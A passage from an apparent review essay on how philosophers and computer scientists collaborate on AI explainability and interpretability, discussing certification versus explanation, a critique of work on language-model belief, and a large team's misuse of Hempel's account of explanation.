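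Verification also can't answer every complaint. Even if the bank's model predicted repayment perfectly, Sara could still object to its use of her postcode, but she would first have to know about it. Afroogh and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. Certification is a good reason to rely on a system, but people may also want to know whether it treated them fairly.

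### Arrangements for working together

The exchange about belief needed little organisation. According to their paper's acknowledgements, Levinstein and Herrmann got the code and data from Azaria and Mitchell, whose work they were criticising, and used the Center for AI Safety's computers. They also presented their work there and at two universities. Without the code and data, it would have been much harder to show that the fault lay in the method and not in their own reconstruction of it.

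Other collaborations are more formal. Williams and colleagues mostly work at the University of Copenhagen, in its Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence and its computer science department. They published their argument in a machine-learning venue's track for position papers. They recommend more such tracks, along with joint supervision of students, shared grants and residencies for philosophers at laboratories. The proposals are sensible, but Williams and colleagues don't offer evidence of what these residencies have achieved.

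Longo and colleagues wrote a manifesto together. Its 19 authors include two members of philosophy departments, Páez and Speith, as well as computer scientists and a specialist in law and technology. They agreed on 27 open problems in nine categories and suggested research directions for each. This agenda is useful but hard to credit with later results. One of the problems it raised in 2023 was how to use the field's terms, and in 2026 Afroogh and colleagues still found no consistent definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability".

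Large mixed teams can also get the other discipline wrong. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 that draws on both philosophy and computer science, want AI explanations to meet the standards of science. They offer Hempel's account of explanation as a model. On that account, to explain something is to deduce it from laws, which they describe as identifying causal relationships. But a deduction from laws can fail to identify a cause. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't cause the height. Woodward's account would have suited their purpose better, and they come close to it elsewhere in the paper when they tie explanation to what would change under an intervention.
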